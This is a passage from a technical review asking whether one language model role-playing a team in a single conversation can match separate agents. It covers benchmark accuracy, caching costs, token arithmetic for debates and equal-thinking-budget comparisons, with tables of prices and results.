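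AFlow's longer workflows are a harder test, and a single conversation matched the separate agents only approximately. It solved about one more problem on HumanEval but did worse on four of the other five benchmarks, by up to 3.7 points. It kept almost nine tenths of the team's advantage over a plain prompt on GSM8K and DROP, but only a little over half on MATH. On HotpotQA it lost the whole advantage and scored 2.7 points below the plain prompt. Differences between runs can't explain that result, because the standard deviations there were 0.5 points or less. However, all three runs used the same questions, so they give little idea of how the gap would vary on new ones.

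One possible explanation is that the attempts stopped being independent. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, inspected 14 final AFlow workflows from their own experiments and found that seven just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Those three attempts are independent when they are separate calls, but in one conversation the model can see its first attempt when it writes the next two, and may just repeat it. If the HotpotQA workflow had this form, that could explain both the lower score and the shorter output.

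The paper attributes OneFlow's slight gains to the extra context that each role gets in a single conversation. That may be right, but it is odd support for the claim that one conversation can reproduce what separate agents would do. If extra context changes the results, the model was reading different text in the two arrangements.

The results for Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval go in the opposite direction from most of the AFlow results. Using one conversation raised AFlow's score from 86.8% to 90.5%, or about five problems, and OneFlow's from 87.0% to 87.4%. These gains favor using a single conversation, but they are no better evidence of faithful simulation than losses of the same size, because a faithful copy would show no systematic gap in either direction.

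The researchers also used TravelPlanner, a set of 180 trip-planning tasks that require tools and a lot of context. They report that GPT-4o-mini, working in one conversation, matched the teams' success rates with both workflows. Of all their tests, this is closest to the work people give to teams of agents.

The mixed-model pilot is less informative. The researchers used AFlow to design workflows that combined GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 87.0 on HumanEval, 80.0 on MBPP, 93.6 on GSM8K, 55.7 on MATH, 75.1 on HotpotQA and 85.5 on DROP. OneFlow, run in one conversation on GPT-4o-mini, had nearly the same average but scored 5.1 points higher on HumanEval and 3.8 points lower on DROP. The design instructions required a meaningful role for both models, even if one of them would have done better alone. The researchers did not run Claude 3.5 Haiku in a single conversation, and they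 acknowledge that a well-designed mixed team could do better. The pilot therefore shows that mixing two models doesn't automatically help, but it can't establish that one model can generally replace two.

### When the model has to choose among many roles

In these workflows, code decides whose turn comes next. Li studied what happens when the model has to choose. Li turned each agent into a skill with a short description, instructions for carrying it out and sometimes a tool. One agent then picked from the library of skills.

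Li merged a team's calls to GPT-4o-mini into one call with a section for each skill. With three or four skills, the merged call worked about as well as the team and used roughly half the tokens. Accuracy went from 94% to 92% on GSM8K and from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. Both arrangements scored 100% on HumanEval, but Li checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it solved the problem. Li suggests that a unified context helped on HotpotQA, yet that was the benchmark where a unified context hurt AFlow most, so its effect on this kind of question evidently varies. Li's merged call is also a form of one-pass role-play, so the simulation proposition would not have guaranteed its success.

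Larger libraries caused trouble. Li had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o pick the right skill for a task from synthetic libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. Leaving aside a separate penalty for similar skills, Li fits the results with

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (*N*/κ)^γ)

where *N* is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has fallen to half of α, and γ controls how steep the fall is. For GPT-4o-mini, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. Li calls the fall a phase transition, but with these values the curve passes through roughly 72% at 50 skills and 45% at 100, which is a steep slope rather than a cliff.

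Similarity between skills mattered as much as their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When Li replaced these with ten pairs of similar skills, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Longer instructions made no clear difference. In libraries of 60 or more skills, letting the model choose a group first and then a skill within it raised accuracy from about 45% to about 84% for GPT-4o-mini and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o.

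These figures probably overstate the practical damage. In the test with groups, "Compute Total" counted as a wrong choice when the expected skill was "Calculate Sum", although either would add up the numbers. Li measured only the choice of skill, not the final answer, and acknowledges this limitation.

Separate agents can have this problem too, because a lead agent picking one of 200 specialists from their descriptions faces the same choice. A single agent can also choose in two stages. Li's results are therefore a reason to organise a large set of roles, whether one agent or several carry them out. A simulated team of three to ten experts is well below the size at which accuracy fell, though nearly identical descriptions could still cause errors.

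### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3 8B are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and most of these benchmarks leave little room for a team to help. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter. With Qwen3-VL-8B and equal computation, workflows did worse than a single agent on two existing sets of document questions, but scored 39.28 higher on a set that the researchers had made harder. If the researchers made it harder by keeping only questions that a single agent gets wrong, that selection accounts for part of the gain. Still, two arrangements can easily tie on a benchmark where neither helps much.

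Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that the advantage of multi-agent systems shrinks as models improve, so better models may also reduce the need for a team. Their finding is about single agents in general, not conversations that imitate a particular team.

The closest tests on newer models compare teams with baselines other than the same workflow run in one conversation. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jwalapuram and colleagues used a vote among five independent answers as the single-agent baseline. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) used one direct call to a GPT-5.4 model. On a navigation puzzle, AFlow's workflows averaged 0.89 while the best direct call scored 0.10, but on a Sudoku task the direct call scored slightly higher, 0.98 against 0.95. The navigation puzzle would be a much better test of simulation than HumanEval,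 because the workflows have a large gain there that a single conversation could preserve or lose.

*MiroFlow* (2026) compares a single GPT-5 agent with a GPT-5 team of a main agent and sub-agents. The team generally did better, but the single agent did better on GAIA-Val, where tasks tend to proceed step by step. Each agent in the team had its own limit on turns, so the team could take more turns in total than the single agent.

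*Context as a Resource* (Tian, Hu and Du, 2026) shows a risk of long shared histories more directly. The researchers ran several tasks through one continuous session with a DeepSeek model from 2026. The model completed 74.5% of the tasks that involved only coding. When another request arrived with an instruction not to modify the code, the model sometimes applied it to the coding work already under way, and the success rate was 33.3%. The lower figure seems to come from only 12 cases, and the two sets of tasks differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the same mistake could happen in any conversation that keeps old role instructions. If the Lisbon critic is told not to change bookings, that instruction is still in the context when the model next writes as the guide.

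Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a team by hand for a task that suits separate contexts. The task is to use long tables of share prices to work out when each of several investors would have reached a profit or loss target. One agent extracts the prices relevant to an investor, another does the calculation from that short extract, and ordinary code runs the investors' cases in parallel and compares the results. GPT-5 got 57.0% of the questions right with a vote among five answers and 96.5% with this team. GPT-4o did not benefit. The gain for GPT-5 is much larger than any difference between separate and single execution in the GPT-4o-mini tests, and the team depends on the kind of separate contexts that the simulation proposition excludes. But the code also contributes to the gain, because it does the final comparison. Running the same steps in one growing conversation would show how much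 of the gain comes from keeping the contexts separate.

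## What does each arrangement cost in tokens, time and money?

If one conversation and a team of separate agents give similar answers, the choice between them may depend on cost. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* argues that one conversation never costs more than separate calls with the same content, and usually costs less. The argument depends on how much text the model has to reread and what providers charge for rereading it.

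### Reading, writing and the KV cache

On each call, the model reads its context and writes an answer. It can process the whole context at once but writes one token at a time, so writing is slower. Writing is also more expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million tokens of ordinary input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

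Most of what a model reads is text it has already processed, because the software re-sends the full context on every call. A KV cache reduces the computation this repetition requires. As a model reads, it computes intermediate states for each token, called keys and values, which let it refer back to that token later. OpenAI describes how a provider can save these states and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. If one word changes, the model has to process everything from that word onward again.

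| Dollars per million tokens | Ordinary input | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

The cache-write prices are for the shortest lifetime, which is five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Rereading cached text has become much cheaper. OpenAI's discount was 50% when it introduced prompt caching in *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), and is now 95% on Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists cached text at $1.00 per million tokens on Claude Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1, with ordinary input at $10 on both.

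Cached text stays in the context, and the model refers back to all of it for every new token. A longer history therefore takes more computation, even when none of it needs to be processed again.

### Two formulas and an example

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* gives a formula for each arrangement. Leaving out constant factors, they are

cost of separate calls = Σ (*L*ₜ + *g*ₜ)

cost of one conversation = Σ (Δ*L*ₜ + *g*ₜ)

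where the sum runs over all turns *t*, *L*ₜ is the length of the text that the agent sees at turn *t*, Δ*L*ₜ is the part of it that is new since the previous turn, and *g*ₜ is the number of tokens that the model writes. The first formula assumes that separate calls never share a cache. The second treats cached text as free. Both count a token of reading and a token of writing as equal, although the second now costs five times as much.

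Suppose a task description has 2,000 tokens, and four participants speak in turn, each reading everything before it and then writing 500 tokens. If we ignore the role instructions for now, separate calls without a cache read 2,000 + 2,500 + 3,000 + 3,500 = 11,000 tokens. One cached conversation processes the 2,000-token task once and then 500 new tokens at each of the next three turns, for a total of 3,500. The model writes 2,000 tokens in both cases.

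One conversation therefore needs less than a third of the reading, but it costs only about 30% less. At the prices for Fable 5.2, the separate calls cost 16.8 cents, with 8.8 cents for reading and 8 cents for writing. The conversation costs 11.7 cents. It writes 3,500 tokens to the cache and reads 7,500 back for about 3.7 cents, and its output costs the same 8 cents. One-pass role-play is cheaper still, at 9.6 cents, because the model reads the task once and writes all four parts in a single call.

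Anthropic's *Pricing* gives an example with similar proportions, an hour-long coding session on Claude Opus 5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The session costs $0.705 without caching and $0.525 if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. Output accounts for $0.375 of both totals, so caching could not halve the cost even if it covered all the input.

### Separate agents can share a cache too

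The 30% saving disappears if the separate calls also use a cache. The provider compares only the text, so it doesn't matter whether the programmer thinks of two calls as two agents or as one conversation. If each call sends the task, then the earlier messages in the same order, and only then the role instructions, four separate agents can reuse the same stored text and pay the same 11.7 cents. (They must belong to the same organisation, and on some platforms to the same workspace.)

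However, programmers often put the role first. On Claude, the cached text begins with the tool descriptions, then the system prompt, then the messages. If the first agent's system prompt begins "You are a budget expert" and the second's begins "You are a local guide", the two contexts differ almost from the start, so the second agent has to process the whole shared history again.

The same rule affects a role-switching conversation. If the software edits the tool list to give each role different tools, it invalidates the entire cache at every turn. OpenAI's workaround is to keep the full list in place and restrict which tools the model may call. Replacing old turns with a summary also breaks the cache match from the first changed token, so the next call can cost more even though the history is shorter.

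The proposition about simulating a team assumed that the software replaces the system message at each turn, which on most models would prevent it from reusing the cached conversation. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI puts top-level instructions after the conversation, so the software can change them at every turn while the earlier text stays in the cache, and old roles' instructions don't build up in the history. OpenAI charges the ordinary input price for these instructions each time, but a short role description costs little. The version of the simulator covered by the proof is therefore affordable on these models.

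*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut costs on long agent tasks by 41% to 80% compared with no caching, using the best strategy for each of four models. Most of the saving came from caching a large system prompt that was the same on every request. Caching the conversation and tool results as well added little. The experiment did not compare one agent with several, but if several agents have the same long system prompt, each can get most of that saving.

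### When separation is cheaper

Agents with private documents don't need to read each other's documents. Suppose four agents each read the 2,000-token task and their own 20,000-token document, then each write a 500-token report. A fifth call then takes the task and the four reports as input and produces a 500-token conclusion.

The four separate agents read 22,000 tokens each and the last call reads 4,000, for a total of 92,000. In one conversation, every document stays in the history, so the five calls read 22,000, 42,500, 63,000, 83,500 and 84,000 tokens, for a total of 295,000. Of these, 84,000 are new and 211,000 come from the cache.

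By the formulas, one conversation still uses fewer tokens than separate agents, 84,000 against 92,000, because cached tokens count as zero. At Fable 5.2 prices, however, the conversation costs more. Writing to the cache costs 84 cents and reading from it another 4 cents, for a total of 88 cents, while the separate agents need no cache and their input costs about 74 cents.

The difference grows when each role needs many calls, as agents with tools do. The table below assumes that each of the four document readers makes ten calls, and it ignores the text that the tools add. Here the separate agents also use a cache, each for its own document.

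| Cost of reading, ten calls per role | Separate agents | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| At Claude Fable 5 prices | $1.93 | $3.16 |
| At Claude Fable 5.2 prices | $1.07 | $1.26 |

Keeping contexts separate saves 39% at the older prices and 15% at the newer ones, so cheaper rereading has removed much of the financial reason to do it. Separation can also save money on models that charge more for long prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens, and a shared history reaches that length sooner than separate ones.

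Thinking tokens can also make a shared history longer. On recent Claude models, earlier reasoning stays in the context by default, and Anthropic counts it as input when the model reads it from the cache. The context for the fourth participant in one conversation may therefore include the intermediate reasoning of the first three, whereas separate agents usually pass on only their reports.

### What the workflow experiments cost

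*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports costs for the two kinds of workflow it compares, AFlow's longer ones and OneFlow's more economical ones. Each figure is the cost of running a whole test set with GPT-4o-mini.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | $0.198 | $0.198 | $0.026 | $0.020 |
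| MBPP | $0.393 | $0.283 | $0.070 | $0.063 |
| GSM8K | $1.134 | $0.697 | $0.623 | $0.387 |
| MATH | $2.343 | $2.039 | $0.819 | $0.677 |
| HotpotQA | $1.438 | $0.530 | $0.278 | $0.278 |
| DROP | $0.771 | $0.345 | $0.322 | $0.284 |

The figures for one conversation are estimates that assume an ideal cache. The researchers took the final list of messages and counted each prompt once as input and each answer once as output. No provider in the price table above charges this way, because they all bill for rereading earlier messages.

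The largest reported saving, 63% on HotpotQA, also seems to be an error. The paper reports an average of 5,572 input tokens and 655 output tokens for each of the 800 questions. At $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, the rates that reproduce the table's other costs to within a few percent, the total is about $0.98 rather than the reported $0.530. The saving would then be 32%, and the conversation also scored lower on this benchmark.

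A cache can't explain all of the other savings either, because it doesn't change how much the model writes. On GSM8K, the average output fell from 1,107 to 840 tokens per question, which accounts for almost two fifths of the money saved. On MATH, shorter output accounts for about half. On HumanEval, the output hardly changed and made up about three quarters of the cost, so a cache could save little.

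Using a shorter workflow saved more than sharing one conversation. OneFlow with separate calls was cheaper than AFlow in one conversation on every benchmark, although with Claude 3.5 Haiku, OneFlow's workflows cost more than AFlow's on HumanEval and MATH. The mixed-model team cost about $6.40 for all six test sets, close to the $6.28 for the AFlow team that ran only on GPT-4o-mini. OneFlow in one conversation cost $1.71. Most of the difference between the mixed-model team and OneFlow comes from the design of the workflow, not from the lack of a shared cache.

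The tests on Qwen-3 8B used a real cache and measured time directly. AFlow took 53.5 seconds per problem in one conversation and 55.0 with separate calls, even though the single conversation read more tokens. The paper concludes that efficiency "remains stable", but this is less true of OneFlow. In one conversation, its time per problem rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds, and its throughput fell 31%, from 2.47 to 1.70 problems per second.

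### How the cost of a debate grows

In a debate, the number of agents matters more than it does in a sequence of turns, because each additional agent reads the others and gives them something more to read. Let *N* be the number of agents, *R* the number of rounds, *q* the length of the question and *a* the length of an answer. In the first round, each agent reads only the question. In every later round, each agent reads the question, its own previous answer and the answers of *K* peers. The total reading is

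*RNq* + (*R* − 1)*N*(*K* + 1)*a*

and the total writing is *RNa*. If every agent reads all the others, *K* is *N* − 1, and the second term becomes (*R* − 1)*N*²*a*. Doubling the number of agents doubles the writing but quadruples this part of the reading.

With a 2,000-token question, 500-token answers and three rounds, five agents read 55,000 tokens and write 7,500. Ten agents read 160,000 and write 15,000. If each of the ten reads answers from only two peers, they read 90,000 in total. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates in which ten agents each read up to 140 tokens from each of nine peers, so one round should add at most 10 × 9 × 140 = 12,600 tokens. They measured 12,752 extra tokens with one model on maths problems, which is a close match if their figure covers a single round.

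Caching can remove most of the growth in price, though it doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Suppose the program sends all ten agents the same question and the same list of all ten answers, in the same order, with any individual instructions at the end. Only 12,000 of the 160,000 tokens are new text, and the agents can read the rest from the cache. At the prices for Fable 5.2, reading costs about $0.15 instead of $1.28, and the $0.60 for writing becomes the larger expense. If the program leaves each agent's own answer out of its list, or puts it first, the lists no longer match and much of the saving is lost.

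Badly organised teams can use far more tokens than these formulas suggest. In *Compositional Skill Execution in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (ICML 2026), Mihyang Kim compared four single models and four team designs on a task with three dependent stages. A team of mid-priced models needed as many rounds as a single premium model but used five times as many tokens. The worst design used 55 times as many tokens as the best baseline.

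A team that uses five times as many tokens as a single model can cost much less than five times as much if it runs on a cheaper model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2 for ordinary input and output, so a team running on Sonnet would cost about 25% more than a single model running on Fable. The price difference between these two models is too small to offset a 55-fold increase in tokens.

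The comparison also shows that cutting down on messages can make teams less successful. When Kim gave the agents the full history instead of a truncated one, the teams' success rate rose from 50% to 100%. Pipelines of fixed roles were the best design when the agents had full information, and loops of peer review were best when they started with none. The study had only 132 trials for eight configurations under two conditions, or about eight per combination if evenly divided, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other tasks.

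### How much time do parallel agents save?

The time an arrangement takes depends mostly on how much the model writes in sequence. In the Qwen-3 8B tests, every method, from a single chain of thought to the longest AFlow workflow, produced between 26 and 34 tokens per second. The five-sample vote took 17.4 seconds, about as long as writing the samples one after another would take. Because the samples don't depend on one another, the model could have written them in parallel in about 3.5 seconds with enough hardware.

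If the three Lisbon experts each take ten seconds and a final summary takes another ten, one conversation takes 40 seconds and a parallel team takes 20. A fourth expert would add ten seconds to the conversation but wouldn't lengthen the team's run. Real tasks rarely divide so neatly. The two-agent teams in the previous section, which shared partial results, were roughly one and a half to two times as fast as one agent.

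Caching saves less time than money. It shortens the wait before the first word of an answer but not the time the model takes to write the rest. *Don't Break the Cache* found that this wait fell by 6% to 31%, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell by 21% to 23%, whichever parts of the context the researchers cached.

Parallel agents can also miss the cache by starting too early. On Claude, the stored text becomes available only after the first response begins. If four agents on Fable 5.2 start together with the same 100,000-token document, each processes it at the ordinary input price, for a total of $3.20. The program can instead send one request that loads the document into the cache without generating output, and start the four agents when it finishes. Reading then costs $1.08, and the only delay is the time needed to process the document once.

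## Does a team, simulated or real, beat the same model thinking alone for as long?

A team usually spends more tokens than a single agent, and models tend to answer better when they reason for longer. A team can therefore win just because it did more thinking. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to remove this advantage by giving one agent and several kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens. They also argue theoretically that one agent should do at least as well as a team. The argument is valid but assumes an ideal reader, which language models are not.

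### The information argument

Let *C* be everything a single agent can see, *Y* the correct answer, and *M* the messages that the agents in a team pass to one another. The agents write *M* from *C*, perhaps with some randomness, so *M* = *g*(*C*). The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much *C* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. According to a standard theorem, the data processing inequality,

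*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

In the Lisbon example, the budget expert reads three hotel pages and reports "950 euros, 50 over". That report can't contain more information about the right plan than the pages and the draft it came from.

Tran and Kiela turn this into a result about errors. Let *P*ₑ(*X*) be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve if it saw only *X*. Then

*P*ₑ(*C*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*M*)

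The proof shows that a reader with the full context can imitate any method that answers from the messages. The reader can write the same messages with the same probabilities, then apply the method to them and ignore the context, which gives the same error rate. The best method for a reader of the full context is therefore at least as good as the best method for a reader of the messages, and it may be better because it can also use the context directly.

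### What the argument leaves out

*P*ₑ is a minimum over all possible methods, including many that no language model could carry out. The proof doesn't involve the number of thinking tokens. A real model has limited computation and overlooks things in long texts. It also can't ignore the context in the way the proof requires, because the whole context affects every word it writes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a closely related result and points out that it doesn't imply any ranking of debate and independent sampling when both use the same number of tokens, so they have to be compared by experiment.

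The inequality is a poor guide to whether extra text will improve an answer. A chain of thought adds no information about the answer, since the model produces it from its context, yet it often improves the answer a great deal. For example, the four prices in the Lisbon plan already determine the total, but adding them up still helps. Written role-play adds no information either, because the model writes the budget expert's and the critic's lines from the context and what it learned in training. Any gain must come from the extra computation or from better use of the information the model already had.

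The proof also assumes that the agents produce their messages from *C* alone. This fails if one of them has a private document, searches the web or runs a program, because that gives it new evidence. If the single agent gets the same documents and tool results, the argument applies again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three ways in which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different evidence, an outside check filters out wrong corrections, or different models make different mistakes. Separate pieces of evidence can be useless until someone combines them. For example, if three agents each know one random binary digit and must work out whether the number of ones is odd, they need all three digits, because any two reveal nothing about the answer.

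Agents don't necessarily combine their evidence well, though. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five agents debate which of four candidates to choose. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six other criteria that favoured the right one. A single call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The debate was right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, and used 23,604 tokens. When agents saw the same partial evidence and voted without communicating, they were right 1.0% of the time and used nearly the same number of tokens as the debate. But agents who received irrelevant messages from other questions were right 24.8% of the time, so the debate's lead over the vote may not come from shared evidence.

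### One agent and five teams on the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela used two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence: FRAMES, and the MuSiQue questions that take four steps. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent got the whole thinking budget for one call. Each team had to divide the same budget among its members, in one of five designs:

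- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtasks:** a planner splits the question into separate parts, and workers handle them in parallel.
- **Roles:** a solver, a second solver, a fact extractor and a sceptic all get the full question, and an aggregator combines their work.
- **Debate:** two agents answer independently and criticise each other before an aggregator decides.
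- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
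| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because the models hardly reason on such a small budget. The teams may also have won because they make several calls, and the messages between agents may not count as thinking, so later agents could build on reasoning outside the budget.

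The single agent has the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens upward. Its lead over the best team peaks at 3 percentage points with 1,000 tokens and shrinks to 0.3 points with 10,000. The word "outperform" in the paper's title is fair for the middle budgets, but at the largest budget the single agent, the role team, the debate and the ensemble are practically tied. The sequential team hardly improves beyond 2,000 tokens and ends about 4 points behind.

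Averaging also hides differences between models. On MuSiQue with 10,000 tokens, the Llama model scored 41.7% alone and 36.0% with debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.8% alone and 45.8% with debate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate scored 3 to 5 points higher than the single agent on MuSiQue at every budget from 500 tokens upward. Tran and Kiela treat two systems as tied when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient standard for a tie, so this advantage could be real. It doesn't appear on FRAMES, where the same model did about equally well either way at the two largest budgets.

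The token budget was an upper limit, and the single agent often used much less. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The team did worse despite writing more reasoning, although Gemini's token counts are approximate.

The two arrangements also got different questions right. Of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly both ways, 124 only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential team. Choosing the correct answer whenever either arrangement had it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. Part of this may be ordinary variation, since two differently worded prompts to one agent would also produce different mistakes. But Tran and Kiela found that the team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities in its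 reasoning. This helped when the single agent had stopped too early and hurt when the team drifted from the question. In 23 cases, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

None of these models is close to the best of late 2026. Tran and Kiela did run a series of Gemini versions on MuSiQue without a limit on thinking. Both the single agent and the sequential team did better with newer versions, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

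### What happens when the context is corrupted?

The information argument compares a team with an agent that makes perfect use of its context, *C*. Tran and Kiela extend it to an agent that effectively has only a damaged version, *C̃*. The inequality guarantees that *C* contains at least as much information as the team's messages, but *C̃* may contain less. If a single agent loses enough information when reading, a team that splits up or filters the text could do better.

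To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the context in four ways and compared one Qwen3-30B agent with the sequential team on MuSiQue, giving each 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with a mask symbol, the two were about level at 50%, and the team was ahead at 70%. Replacing tokens with random words produced the same reversal more clearly. When they deleted tokens instead, the single agent led slightly even at the heaviest level. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, although by less than with clean text.

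The team started from the same damaged text as the single agent, so an ideal reader of that text could have matched the team. The reversal therefore shows that the single agent made poorer use of what was left, not that the team recovered lost information. The single agent may have done worse because one long line of reasoning is easier to derail than a series of short steps.

Few users have documents in which 70% of the words are random. The irrelevant sentences are more like the material people hope to keep out by using separate contexts, and with those the team never beat the single model. But adding a few sentences is a mild test, and short extracts did help GPT-5 a great deal with Jwalapuram and colleagues' long tables of share prices. The benefit of separate contexts probably depends on how much irrelevant material the extracts leave out.

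### Other tests of teams that share one model

Several other 2026 experiments found little or no benefit from having copies of one model work together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, for three rounds. The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error, so the debate's extra tokens brought no detectable gain. A second design, in which a model combines the answers of several others, did clearly worse, scoring about 7 points below voting that used the same number of tokens.

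The same paper reanalyses nine earlier studies, including those by Tran and Kiela, Jwalapuram and colleagues, and Smit and colleagues. A team had beaten a single direct answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the same model was sampled repeatedly instead. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were designed to audit claims about teams, so this average doesn't represent the literature.

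Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams consistently did worse than a vote among independent chains of thought and cost up to ten times as much.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of one to eight agents. Each agent had a personality, beliefs and an area of expertise, and they spoke in turn for three rounds. Every agent read the whole conversation so far, so the system closely resembles a role-switching conversation. Accuracy fell as the group grew with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but typically rose to a peak before falling with models of 70 and 72 billion. On logical subjects, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was about 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one.

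Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the decline to the burden of coordination, because the decline persisted when they padded every conversation to the same length with neutral text. Their evidence for the exact shape of the curve is weak. They used 17 questions per subject and repeated each run three times, so the rise in abstract algebra from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four is a difference of six answers out of 51. Their comparison with a single chain of thought is more convincing. The single chain matched or beat the best group on difficult reasoning tasks, and it did much better on competition problems from AIME 2025, even though the groups produced far more text. Results for coding and open-ended writing were mixed.

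*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers and chain of thought with four kinds of team, using one 7-billion-parameter model. It also found that more structure did not consistently improve reasoning.

Some apparent gains from teams come from better instructions for one member. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), an automatic search for better prompts raised a single agent's score by 0.097. A team with a planner and a critic scored another 0.015 higher, which was not statistically significant, and needed 79% more calls. Someone who compared only the finished team with the original agent would have credited the team with the whole improvement.

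### Research ideas and feedback on papers

Most of these tests have one correct answer, and discussion might be more useful where many answers are acceptable. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In its system, several agents debate and revise proposals for new research. In one comparison, a single agent chose a problem, drafted a proposal, reviewed it by the same five criteria that the team's critic used, and revised it, all in one response. Over 30 topics, the single agent scored 33.0 overall, 19.2 for novelty, 11.7 for expected effectiveness and 51.7 for feasibility. The paper describes feasibility as nearly unchanged, so a score of 50 apparently means a tie with the full system.

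That is a large loss, and the single response is much like one-pass role-play with a writer and a reviewer. However, the team could revise its proposal over several rounds, and the paper doesn't say whether the single agent could use as many tokens. The result may come from the separate critic, the additional revision or both.

It also matters who judges the quality. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, built two multi-agent debate tools for reviewing papers and registered their plan before running the experiment. They had the feedback judged by the people who could best judge it, the papers' own authors. For each of 44 meta-analyses in economics (studies that combine the results of earlier ones), its authors received three AI reports, one from a single pass by a leading model and two from the debate tools. They ranked the reports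 by how useful they would be for improving the paper, without knowing which was which.

Havranek and Irsova expected their tools to win, but the authors who ranked the three reports preferred the single pass. On average, they placed it 0.66 places above one tool (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 above the other (0.16 to 0.95), which had used about thirty times as many tokens. All three reports followed the same template and were about the same length. This prevented authors from simply favouring the longest report, but it may also have cut useful points from the debates.

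Gemini, the only AI judge whose model family had written none of the reports, would have reversed the result by ranking the more expensive debate tool first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first. It is therefore risky to conclude from AI ratings alone that debate improves open-ended work. Havranek and Irsova measured how useful authors found the reports on finished papers in one field, so the results could differ for early drafts or research ideas.

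### Several perspectives in one chain of thought

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, simulate an exchange among different perspectives without being told to. If so, an explicit team would add less to these models than to older ones.

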